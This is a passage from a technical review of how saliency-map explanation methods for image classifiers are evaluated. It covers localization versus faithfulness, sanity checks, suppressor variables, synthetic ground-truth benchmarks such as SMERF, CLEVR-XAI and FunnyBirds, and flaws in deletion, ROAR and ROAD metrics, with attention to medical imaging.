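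The test images had one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the blocked part. For each map, Taimeskhanov and colleagues took the square root of the sum of squared values in the blocked rows and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. The score is therefore not the share of the map that lies in the blocked rows. A correct map scores 0 and a completely uniform one would score 49, on the scale of 0 to 100 that Taimeskhanov and colleagues use in a 2025 summary for the IJCAI conference:

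| Method | Pairs of real photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Every method except HiResCAM highlights the blocked region to some extent, and Eigen-CAM does so more than a uniform map would. This happens because these methods give each feature map a single weight. Suppose a feature map responds to fur, and the network uses this response for the dog at the top of the image. Grad-CAM gives the whole feature map a positive weight, so it also highlights the fur of the dog at the bottom, which is in the blocked region. An annotator would have outlined both dogs, so localization scores would count the highlight on the bottom dog as correct.

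HiResCAM's zero follows from the design of the test, because the gradient is exactly zero wherever the network has no connection and HiResCAM multiplies by the gradient cell by cell. This network has more than one fully connected layer, so the result does not mean that HiResCAM's map of the visible part is exact.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about an untrained network with one convolutional layer, one linear layer and random weights. If the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image is not black, including in a half of the image that cannot affect the network's output. The theorem is weaker evidence than the experiment because trained weights are not random, and because Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, so random totals will average above zero anyway.

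### From feature-map cells to pixels

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last layer of a typical network has a grid of only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells, as Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*. Software that stretches this grid over the image usually blends smoothly between the centres of neighbouring cells. In a 7 by 7 grid, each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and the blending turns a single active cell into a blob 64 pixels wide that is brightest in the middle.

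How well the blob fits a lesion depends partly on where the lesion lies on the grid. Suppose the network relies only on a square lesion of 32 by 32 pixels. If the lesion coincides with one cell, 56 percent of the enlarged map's score falls inside it. If the lesion is shifted half a cell right and half a cell down, it overlaps four cells, and only 25 percent of the score falls inside, whether one of the four cells is active or all four are equally active. Relevance mass accuracy is therefore less than half as high in the second case, although the network relies on the lesion in both.

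Agreement also depends on the shape of the annotated region. A blob may fit a compact, rounded tumour well, but it cannot follow a branching vessel or a ragged edge. Domeniconi and colleagues give the example of a dermatologist judging whether a mole's border is irregular, for whom a map of the mole's general area is useless. A difference in IoU between two lesion types may therefore reflect the lesions' outlines rather than how the network uses them.

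Each cell in a late layer also combines information from a much larger area of the image than the square beneath it, because every convolutional layer mixes neighbouring values. In the blocked network, Taimeskhanov and colleagues disconnected 9 of the 14 rows of cells, or 64 percent of the grid, but only the bottom 24 percent of the image lost all influence on the output. The 40 percent of the image just above that can still affect the score through cells higher up, yet HiResCAM's enlarged map is blank over nearly all of it. HiResCAM's guarantee applies exactly only to the cells of the last feature map, so it becomes approximate when the map is laid over the image's pixels.

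Earlier layers have finer grids, such as 56 by 56, but Domeniconi and colleagues point out that maps from these layers are usually noisy and less specific to the class. Their method, RefineCAM, uses the maps from deeper layers to clean up the finer ones.

### Scattered gradients and redrawn edges

Gradient methods avoid the coarse grid because they compute a value for each pixel. The plain gradient is exact for tiny changes, but it can look like noise. An edge-detecting filter subtracts the brightness on one side from the brightness on the other, so neighbouring pixels can have gradients of opposite sign.

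In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) work out the gradient for a small network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over the image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the filter weights that touch it at positions where the response was not set to zero. In an evenly bright area, the responses at all nine positions are either all kept or all set to zero, so every pixel has the same gradient. For an edge filter, that gradient is zero because the weights sum to zero. An exact gradient map of a network with such a filter would be blank inside an evenly bright lesion and bright around its rim, so its IoU with the lesion would be low.

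Guided Backpropagation gives much cleaner pictures than the ordinary gradient because it also discards negative gradients at each ReLU, a step networks commonly use to set negative responses to zero. Both methods work backward from the class score to the pixels, and both block the gradient at every unit that the ReLU had set to zero.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain the effect of this rule in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They begin with a network of random filters. The filters active on a given image patch are those that resemble it at least slightly. Adding up many active filters cancels their differences and leaves what they share, which is a picture of the patch. The ordinary gradient multiplies each filter by a later weight that may be positive or negative, so even the shared part cancels and the result is noise. Guided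 Backpropagation keeps only the positive weights, so the filters add up to the patch and the overlapping patches add up to the image, regardless of which class the map is supposed to explain.

Small filters make this possible because a moderate number of them is enough to redraw a small patch. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, a random convolutional network with 64 filters redrew a cat more clearly than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units, which had to reconstruct the whole image at once.

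After training, the first layer mostly responds to edges, so the map keeps outlines and loses patches without edges. Nie and colleagues therefore call the result partial image recovery. They altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

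A map of outlines can localize an object well if that object has the sharpest edges in the image. This may help explain why Guided Backpropagation had a higher relevance mass accuracy than the plain gradient in the computer-generated scenes described earlier. On a brain scan, such a map could just as well trace the skull.

### Propagation rules that forget the class

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) identifies a different reason why some propagation methods produce explanations that don't depend on the class. A common variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), also used by Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop, passes back only positive contributions. Each layer then acts as a matrix of non-negative shares. Multiplying many such matrices mixes the starting values, which specify the class, until they no longer affect the explanation.

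Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 75 percent of its relevance to the unit directly below and 25 percent to the other. The explanation for "cat" starts with all its relevance on the left unit, (1, 0), and the explanation for "dog" starts with all its relevance on the right unit, (0, 1). After one layer they are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). After five layers they are (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52), and the two maps are almost indistinguishable. Negative values can prevent this because they allow contributions to cancel rather than only blend.

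Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet photographs. The affected methods gave nearly identical maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen one. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, did not have this problem. The basic LRP rule didn't either. It keeps both signs and, in common types of network, is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input. Readers therefore need to know which LRP rule a paper used to tell whether its maps depend on the class.

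They say few people had noticed the defect partly because each image in common test collections shows a single object. A map that ignores the class will still highlight that object, so the defect can't be detected from its localization score. They add that the defect may not matter for some uses. Alzheimer's disease, for example, affects the whole brain, and local features may be predictive enough.

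*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets the maps more favourably. It argues that they represent the input information the network used in its decision, rather than the importance of each pixel, and notes that such methods have helped to find spurious correlations. If this is right, the maps may still be informative, but it is unclear whether deletion and insertion should grade them as rankings of pixels.

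### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests that need neither annotations nor altered images. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The other trains a network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95 percent of them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that stays the same in either test cannot explain what the network learned.

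Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially both when the network's weights were randomized and when it was trained on shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed as the weights were randomized. After training on shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence. Although Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight randomization test, it did best on another test of faithfulness in the original Grad-CAM paper, where it had the highest correlation with occlusion maps.

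The positive and negative values in the Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input maps soon lost all correlation with the originals. A viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the maps because both methods multiply the gradient by the input, or approximate this. Taking absolute values, as some localization studies do, hides the sign changes and makes the maps look much more similar than they are.

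Sixt and colleagues later found a bug in the original study's code that kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were randomized. With the corrected code, Guided Backpropagation still did not respond to a random last layer. Nie and colleagues had already found that its map became blurry when the first layer was random. Guided Backpropagation therefore depends on the network's early filters but hardly at all on the layers that decide between classes.

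*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome also depends on the images. Its images contain more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and separate networks learn to name one or the other. In this setting, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed, with maps that highlighted the object that determined the label and differed visibly from the maps of a random network. When an image contains a single object on a plain background, a map has little else to highlight, so similar maps before and after randomization are less surprising.

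Passing the test is weak evidence that a method is faithful to the model. A method that filled its map with random numbers calculated from the weights would pass. Grad-CAM also passes, even though it highlights regions that cannot affect the network's output.

### Regions that carry no information by themselves

Even a perfect map can highlight a region that has no statistical relation to the diagnosis. Such a region is called a suppressor, and Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyse it in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, building on examples that Haufe and colleagues published in 2014. In their simplest case there are two features:

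x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

Here z is the signal, +1 or −1, and is identical to the label, while η is unrelated noise. In a medical image, x₁ might be the brightness of a suspicious area and x₂ the brightness of healthy tissue nearby, with η as the overall exposure of the scan. Consider two patients:

| | z (label) | η (exposure) | x₁ (suspicious area) | x₂ (healthy tissue) | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
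| Patient with a tumour | +1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Patient without a tumour | −1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The suspicious area looks the same in both patients, so it is not enough for a diagnosis. The healthy tissue alone is not enough either, because exposure is unrelated to the disease. The difference between the suspicious area and the healthy tissue always gives the right diagnosis, and the best model computes it with weights of 1 and −1.

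A gradient map of this model gives both regions the same magnitude. If the expert mask covers only the suspicious area, the relevance mass accuracy computed with absolute values is 0.5, even though the model is always right and the map describes it exactly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) cites a proof that gradient methods, LRP and Deep Taylor Decomposition all reduce to the weights in a linear model, so they assign relevance to suppressors. Faithfulness tests based on removing features also treat suppressors as relevant. In a more general version of the example, Wilming and colleagues show that removing x₂ increases the error whenever the noise in the two features is correlated.

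Whether this is a mistake depends on what "important" means. Wilming and colleagues tentatively require an important feature to have a statistical association with the label, and x₂ has none. They favour a method from Haufe and colleagues that uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output. Applied to the formula in the two-patient example, this method gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the map lies entirely on the suspicious area. This is useful to a radiologist who wants to know where the signs of disease are, but it does not show that the output also depends on the healthy tissue. Anyone who wants to know why the model fails when a bright artefact covers that tissue needs the weights.

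A saliency map does not show whether a highlighted region is a suppressor or a shortcut, although the two call for different responses. A shortcut predicts the label by itself and may stop working at another hospital, while a suppressor helps the model interpret the lesion. One way to tell them apart is to test how well the region alone predicts the label. On the Cheng brain tumour dataset, networks classified most images correctly with the tumour hidden, so at least some of the evidence outside the tumour predicts the label by itself.

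## Experiments in which the features a model uses are known

On a real brain scan, nobody knows in advance which pixels a network relies on, so a map that misses the tumour may still be correct. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by creating the images or the network so that they know where the evidence is. The region that holds the evidence then replaces the expert mask in the formula for relevance mass accuracy. The formula now measures faithfulness, because it compares the map with what the model uses instead of what a specialist would mark. This only works if the network uses the evidence that the experimenter put in the image, and some experiments check this much more thoroughly than others.

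### Two meanings of "ground truth"

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, point out that researchers use "ground truth" to mean either the features that determine the label when the data are generated or the features that influence a trained model's prediction, including any shortcuts. Faithfulness can be tested only against the features that influence the prediction.

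*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which a map faithful to the model would disagree with an annotation of the relevant objects. A network was trained on just two images, one per class. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the edge, and the other had a round object in each of these places. The network classified both images correctly. It was also right every time when shown the edge objects alone, but only half the time when shown the central objects alone, which is no better than guessing. A map that correctly left the centre blank would therefore have scored lower against a mask covering both objects. Two training images are an extreme case, and the network had never seen images with an object missing. Still, the result shows that perfect accuracy does not reveal which of several redundant cues a network uses.

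The two meanings also differ for suppressors, which a model may use although they have no relation to the label by themselves.

A network may also need only part of an object. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, generated pictures of artificial cells and marked two regions in each: the whole cell and the features that distinguish its type. Three types of rectangular cell differ only in the colour of their borders, so only the border counts as distinguishing. Someone asked to outline the cell would mark much more than the border. The study's three networks were 95 to 99 percent accurate, but Tjoa and Guan chose the distinguishing features themselves, and accuracy alone cannot confirm that the networks used them.

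### SMERF: training a network to follow a rule

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) objects that ordinary pointing games compare saliency maps with the attributions people expect. People expect a network that recognises baseball bats to use the bat, but it may instead use a player and a glove. Finding such surprises is one of the main reasons for making saliency maps.

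Their benchmark, SMERF, uses images of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects at random positions on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Any of them can be absent, so there are twelve combinations. The team labels the images by a rule and trains a network on them. In the simplest rule, the label is 1 if the large box is present. Another simple rule uses only the letter. A more complex rule requires both boxes, and in four others one object determines which of the others matter. For example, if the small box is present, the label depends on the large box, and otherwise it depends on the letter.

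Kim and colleagues tested the network on new images of every combination to verify that it had learned the rule. Many combinations differ by a single object, so if the network is right on all of them, its answers must depend on the objects in the rule and not on the others. This is much stronger evidence than overall accuracy, because the network cannot get every combination right by using one object as a proxy for another. The test does not establish which part of an object the network uses, since the pointed top of the A might be enough to tell it from the B.

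Some rules depend on something being absent. If the label requires both boxes, an image with one box gets a 0 because the other is missing, and a map cannot highlight an object that isn't there. SMERF therefore specifies no correct object for such images. For the conditional rules, it sometimes counts only the visible part of the reason as correct.

Kim and colleagues counted a map as successful if more than half of its total score lay on the relevant objects. On the simple rules, most methods achieved this on average, except the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Guided Backpropagation and the related DeconvNet. Every method did worse on the complex rules, where LRP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one) only just passed on average. Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially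 every object whatever the rule, so a user could not have told from its maps which rule the network followed.

The black background probably helped some methods. If black pixels enter the network as zeros, any method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel value scores them exactly zero, so the whole map automatically falls on the white objects. None of the four methods that failed on the simple rules uses this multiplication. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst result was far below one half, even for the simple rules.

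### CLEVR-XAI: asking about one object among several

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* tests explanations of a network that answers questions about images, so the relevant object can change while the image stays the same. The 10,000 computer-generated scenes each contain 3 to 10 objects on a plain grey surface. Each of the 39,761 simple questions, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", concerns one object, whose outline serves as the mask. A map that highlights every object therefore scores poorly. The network answered 98.2 percent of these questions correctly.

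The table gives the average relevance mass accuracy for the target object and for all the objects in the scene together.

| Method | Target object | All objects |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.43 | 0.56 |
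| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 |

Integrated Gradients almost never highlighted the background, but it put about a quarter of its score on the wrong objects. Grad-CAM did worst, partly because many targets were small, and its score rose to 0.29 for large targets. The network's design may also have lowered Grad-CAM's score. The network computes its feature maps before it uses the question, so the maps are the same for every question about a scene, and Grad-CAM's single weight per map cannot separate the objects in them.

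To check the masks, the paper repeated the comparison using only questions about colour, which is visible only on the object itself. The scores of the best methods hardly changed (LRP rose from 0.85 to 0.87). The assumption behind the masks is sound for colour questions, because the network must have used at least part of the target object. The check is indirect for other questions, because an object's shadow is a clue to its shape but is left out of the masks, and the network may also need to look at other objects to work out which one the question means.

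The scores are also higher than a user could expect in practice, because the best settings for each method were chosen by comparing its maps with the features the model was known to use. A user can't do this with medical scans, where those features are unknown. The settings made a large difference for Integrated Gradients, which reached 0.71 with the average colour of the scenes as its starting image but only 0.27 with the usual black one.

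The results conflict with the weight-randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues, which Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backpropagation failed. The CLEVR-XAI paper suggests that randomizing the weights may take the test too far from the prediction being explained. The two tests also measure different things, since a method can highlight the right object in a trained network and still be insensitive to the layers that distinguish between classes.

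### Grids of photographs

Another approach is to combine several photographs into one image. *Optimising for Interpretability* (2021) describes a version with grids of 3 by 3 photographs, all of different classes. For each class, the score is the share of the map's positive values that falls on the matching photograph:

grid pointing game score = positive map score in the matching photograph / positive map score in the whole grid

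A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform map scores 1/9. The test needs no object outlines. For a network that uses context, it is also fairer than an ordinary pointing game, because it counts both the car and the road in a photograph of a car as correct.

The grid pointing game assumes that the other photographs contain no evidence for the class. To make this more likely, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99 percent confidence. Even so, the paper reports a grid with two breeds of dog in which the features of one dog influenced the score for the other. A map that highlights both dogs loses points in such a case, even though it may be faithful.

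They therefore built a stricter version, DiFull, by changing the network. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier, so the other photographs cannot affect its score. Two of the four photographs show the same class, which reveals whether a method highlights features of that class even when the network did not use them. In an example from the extended study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), Grad-CAM highlights a butterfly in a photograph that had no connection to the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues later found the same fault when they blocked the lower part of VGG-16.

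DiFull doesn't require checking what the network learned, because the missing connections guarantee that certain regions of the input cannot affect the output. But it doesn't show which parts of the remaining regions the network uses. If a network recognises a dog by its ears, a map that highlights the dog's tail or the grass beside the dog still gets a perfect score.

Rao and colleagues also found that comparisons between methods are often unfair. Class-activation methods usually explain only what happens after the last convolutional layer, while gradient methods trace the output back to the pixels, which is harder. When they applied eleven methods at the same layers, the differences between some of them essentially disappeared. In the 2023 study, they describe a possible trade-off in which maps made at late layers localize better, because those layers already represent whole objects, but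 explain less of the network. Grad-CAM's good localization may therefore be due as much to the layer as to the formula. They also confirmed the earlier trends on deeper networks and found that LRP could outperform every other method, but only with carefully chosen rules.

### FunnyBirds: removing parts of an object

The tests so far check whether a map finds the right object or photograph. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, also test whether it ranks the parts of an object correctly. They generated 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, each defined by its combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Because the birds are computer models, the team can remove a part and render the scene again with an intact background. They then measure the part's importance to the trained network:

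importance of a part = class score for the whole bird − class score without that part

Hesse and colleagues removed random parts from the birds in half of the training images, because a network trained only on complete birds might respond oddly to one without a beak. If the remaining parts fit several species, all of those species count as equally correct during training.

This design measures the effect of removing each feature that defines the species, so it does not assume that the network uses those features. The team also removed background objects one at a time. For VGG-16 and ResNet-50, at least 99 percent of these removals lowered the class score by less than 5 percent.

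Redundant parts can still distort the result. If any three of a bird's five parts are enough to identify it, the network learns in training to stay confident when one is missing. Removing any single part may then barely lower the score, and all five may appear unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation assumes the network processes each part individually, which may not be true.

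The table shows results for four methods on two convolutional networks. The completeness score, from 0 to 1, combines several tests of whether a map picks out the parts the network needs and leaves out the rest. The rank correlation compares the order of the parts in the map with their measured importance. (The paper rescales the correlation to run from 0 to 1, so that 0.5 means no relation. The table converts it back.)

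| Method | Completeness, VGG-16 | Completeness, ResNet-50 | Rank correlation, VGG-16 | Rank correlation, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| RISE | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

All four methods are much better at finding the important parts than at ranking them. The network matters as much as the method. Grad-CAM ranks the parts best on VGG-16 but is nearly useless for this on ResNet-50. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since retraining the networks changed the correlations by at most about 0.06 for the two methods that the team checked.

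Grad-CAM's failure on ResNet-50 is surprising because averaging the gradients does no harm in networks of this design. The coarse grid may be the cause, since the bird parts are fairly small.

The best overall result, a rank correlation of 0.52, came from BagNet, a network that classifies small patches separately and combines the results. A map with one number per location suits BagNet because it treats locations largely independently. The moderate scores elsewhere may reflect the limits of saliency maps in general as well as faults in particular methods.

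### The same birds as silhouettes

Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and newer methods they did not test might do better. The 2026 framework partly updates them, but it mainly covers established methods. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the FunnyBirds images into black-and-white silhouettes and dropped three species that differed from others only in colour. They trained a ResNet-50 on the rest and measured each part's importance by removing it, as before. The network was less accurate than those in the original study, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.89. They argue that the lower accuracy doesn't matter, because the test measures what the network relies on, whether or not its answer is right.

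They used several scores to compare the maps from six methods with the measured importances. One score, similarity, scales both maps to add up to 1, takes the smaller of the two values at each pixel, and sums the results. Identical maps score 1. In the five-region example, the similarity between map B and the true weights is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.03 = 0.23. Another score measures how well a map ranks important pixels above randomly chosen ones, and guessing scores 0.5.

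| Method | Similarity | Ranking of important pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 |

LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image, comes last on similarity and first on ranking. So even when the right answer is known, which method is best depends on how evaluators measure closeness to it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the image into segments. This separates the bird from the background, but both methods still give the wrong importance to the bird's parts. The similarity scores also vary greatly between images. For Integrated Gradients, the standard deviation is larger than the average, so the small differences at the top of the similarity column mean little.

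The way an experiment defines importance can also favour one method. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues ran a similar test on tables of numbers, measuring importance by lowering each number by one small step and recording the change in output. This is almost the definition of a gradient, and the plain gradient scored 0.98 for similarity. Methods that cover parts of the image may have a similar advantage when importance is defined as the effect of removing a part.

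### AttributionLab: setting the weights by hand

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a 17-layer convolutional network by hand instead of training it, so they do not have to work out what it has learned. The network detects certain colours, counts the pixels of each and names the most common one. Every pixel in a coloured patch contributes equally to the count for its colour, and the background contributes nothing. Pixels of the other colours count as evidence against the network's answer.

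They compared maps with these known contributions using an F1 score and set 0.5 as the pass mark. Several methods passed or failed depending on their settings:

- Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed when the replacement value was the true background colour, a very dark grey. They failed with black, although the two colours are almost indistinguishable to the eye.
- LIME passed with two ways of dividing the image into segments and failed with a third.
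- DeepSHAP, an approximation to Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often confused evidence for the answer with evidence against it. It failed once the sign counted.
- Grad-CAM passed, but only for positive evidence and with a blurred version of the correct answer to allow for its coarse maps.

The evidence this network uses is known with certainty, but the network may not resemble a trained one. Its colour detectors respond only to exact colour values, whereas learned filters usually respond more gradually, and this may exaggerate the effect of a slightly wrong replacement value. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the experiment only to find faults. They count a failure as a real weakness in a method, but a method that passes may still fail on other networks.

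They also used the network to check the insertion and deletion scores. The rank correlation between each score's ranking of the explanation methods and the true ranking was 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. When they made the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might, the correlations fell to 0.02 and 0.47.

### Methods that localize well and pass these tests

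LRP has the strongest record. It came first on CLEVR-XAI, was among the best methods on SMERF and could outperform all others on grids of photographs. But LRP is a family of rules, and different rules succeeded in different tests. On CLEVR-XAI, the best version passed back only positive contributions through the hidden layers, a type of rule that Sixt and colleagues found to lose information about the class in deeper networks. A rule that keeps both signs did very poorly there when applied to every layer. Yet on SMERF, that same LRP rule succeeded on every combination of objects when the model's decision rule required both boxes, and no other method did so for any complex decision rule. A good result for LRP therefore applies only to the LRP rule and network tested.

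Integrated Gradients also does well in several of these tests if the replacement value is right. However, its maps of ordinary photographs are scattered. Rao and colleagues found that smoothing the maps improved localization considerably, although the benefit depended on the network.

Grad-CAM localizes large objects well in everyday photographs, and it did best at ranking bird parts on VGG-16. But it came last on CLEVR-XAI and highlighted photographs that could not have affected the output. These faults hardly show when an image has one large object and the network uses it, but they matter more when an image contains several similar structures, such as lung nodules, and only one influences the diagnosis.

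### Medical images and diffuse disease

Kim and colleagues suggest that SMERF gives a rough upper limit on how well a method will do on more complicated real images, and their results with stadium backgrounds support this. Hesse and colleagues found that real backgrounds and textured parts made little difference to their results. The two findings may be compatible, because SMERF penalises any score that falls on the background, while the rank correlation in FunnyBirds only compares the bird's parts with one another.

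A fault found in these simple settings is a good reason to distrust a method on medical scans, but a high rank is only weak evidence that the method will be reliable there. The objects in all these experiments have clear edges, and a designer can remove or disconnect them cleanly. A compact tumour at least has similarly clear edges, but nobody can remove it from a scan and know exactly what healthy tissue would have looked like in its place.

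The designs fit diffuse disease much less well. Scarring may spread through both lungs without a clear border, and no single patch of it is essential to the diagnosis. If a network adds up equal evidence from 50 patches of scarred tissue, removing one patch lowers the output by 2 percent. All 50 patches would then count as unimportant under the 5 percent threshold that FunnyBirds uses, even though together they account for the entire diagnosis.

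## Tests of the scores themselves

Localization and faithfulness scores may disagree because a network relies on something other than the lesion, or because one of the scores measures its target badly. Insertion and deletion ranked explanation methods imperfectly even on Zhang and colleagues' hand-built network, where the team knew the right ranking.

Psychologists have a formula for the effect of such errors on a comparison. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that is not random error, and

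observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

If localization and faithfulness ranked explanation methods identically, their true correlation would be 1. But if the localization score had a reliability of 0.8 and the faithfulness score a reliability of 0.3, the observed correlation would be 0.49, and a reader could mistake this lower value for a conflict between the two properties.

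In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied reliability measures from psychological testing to faithfulness scores. By these measures, a reliable score should rank explanation methods in roughly the same order on most images. They found that the scores can be statistically unreliable and inconsistent, so rankings based on them may be untrustworthy. They also found that studies calculate the scores differently, which can change the results significantly.

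The formula accounts only for random error. Several of the faults below are systematic, and some of them bias the scores against maps that fit the expert mask well.

### Out-of-distribution images and retraining

The deletion test relies on the assumption that the output falls because the evaluator has removed information, but it might also fall because a photograph with a grey hole in it is unlike the training data. Hooker and colleagues raised this objection in 2019 and proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) as a remedy. The evaluator computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels in each, trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network was trained on altered images, a loss of accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried information about the label. With a good map,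 accuracy falls quickly as more pixels are replaced.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) objects that a network retrained on images altered according to the explanations may receive information from the explanations themselves. The shape of the removed region could carry such information. Suppose a method traces the tumour precisely in every brain scan. The altered scans then have a hole in the shape and position of the tumour, and the new network can learn that a small round hole near the base of the brain means "pituitary tumour". Its accuracy stays high although every tumour pixel is gone, so the map gets a low ROAR score. A map that scatters the same number of pixels over the image leaves no such outline. Leakage can therefore make precise localization look unfaithful.

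Retraining also produces a different network. In the five-region example, map A correctly shows that the model relies on the scanner marker. If the marker and the lesion each predict the label, a network retrained without one can use the other. Accuracy stays high in both cases, so ROAR doesn't distinguish map A from map B. It measures whether the remaining data can predict the label, which may be weak evidence of what the original network used.

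*F-Fidelity* fine-tunes the network independently of any explanation, so that it adapts to altered images without learning from the maps. Hesse and colleagues similarly removed random parts from the birds in their training images.

ROAD (remove and debias), which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoids retraining. It fills in the removed pixels by noisy linear imputation, which sets each one to a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little random noise. Because some neighbours are missing too, the software solves for all the missing values together. The result is a smooth patch that blends into its surroundings. It differs less from the images the network was trained on than a blacked-out region does, and its outline is harder to see.

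Domeniconi and colleagues use a version of ROAD that compares two orders of removal:

ROAD = average over k of (output after removing the k least important pixels − output after removing the k most important pixels)

Here k is 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the image, and a higher score is better. In the five-region example, if a filled-in region contributes nothing, the differences for map A are 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, which gives a score of 0.85. Map B scores 0.15.

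These remedies have not made the metrics agree. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, notes that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion usually rank explanation methods differently, and attributes the inconsistency partly to the metrics themselves.

### How the replacement value changes the ranking

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, calculated deletion scores for more than 15 explanation methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared 11 schemes for replacing the deleted pixels, including single values such as zero or the mean, random noise, local averages, shuffled pixels and changes to the image's frequency spectrum. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the scheme, so a researcher could choose one that favours a particular method.

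The reason is visible even in a model that only adds up its inputs. Take

f = 3 × x₁ + 1 × x₂

for an image with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. The output is 8. The plain gradient ranks region 1 first, because its weight is larger (3 against 1). Gradient × Input ranks region 2 first, because it contributes more to the output (5 against 3).

| Replacement | Output when region 1 goes first | Deletion AUC | Output when region 2 goes first | Deletion AUC |
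|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the region to zero | 8, 5, 0 | 4.5 | 8, 3, 0 | 3.5 |
| Darken the region by 1 | 8, 5, 4 | 5.5 | 8, 7, 4 | 6.5 |

Lower scores are better, so Gradient × Input does best with the first replacement value and the plain gradient does best with the second. Both maps describe the model correctly, but they describe different properties of it, and the replacement value determines which property the score measures.

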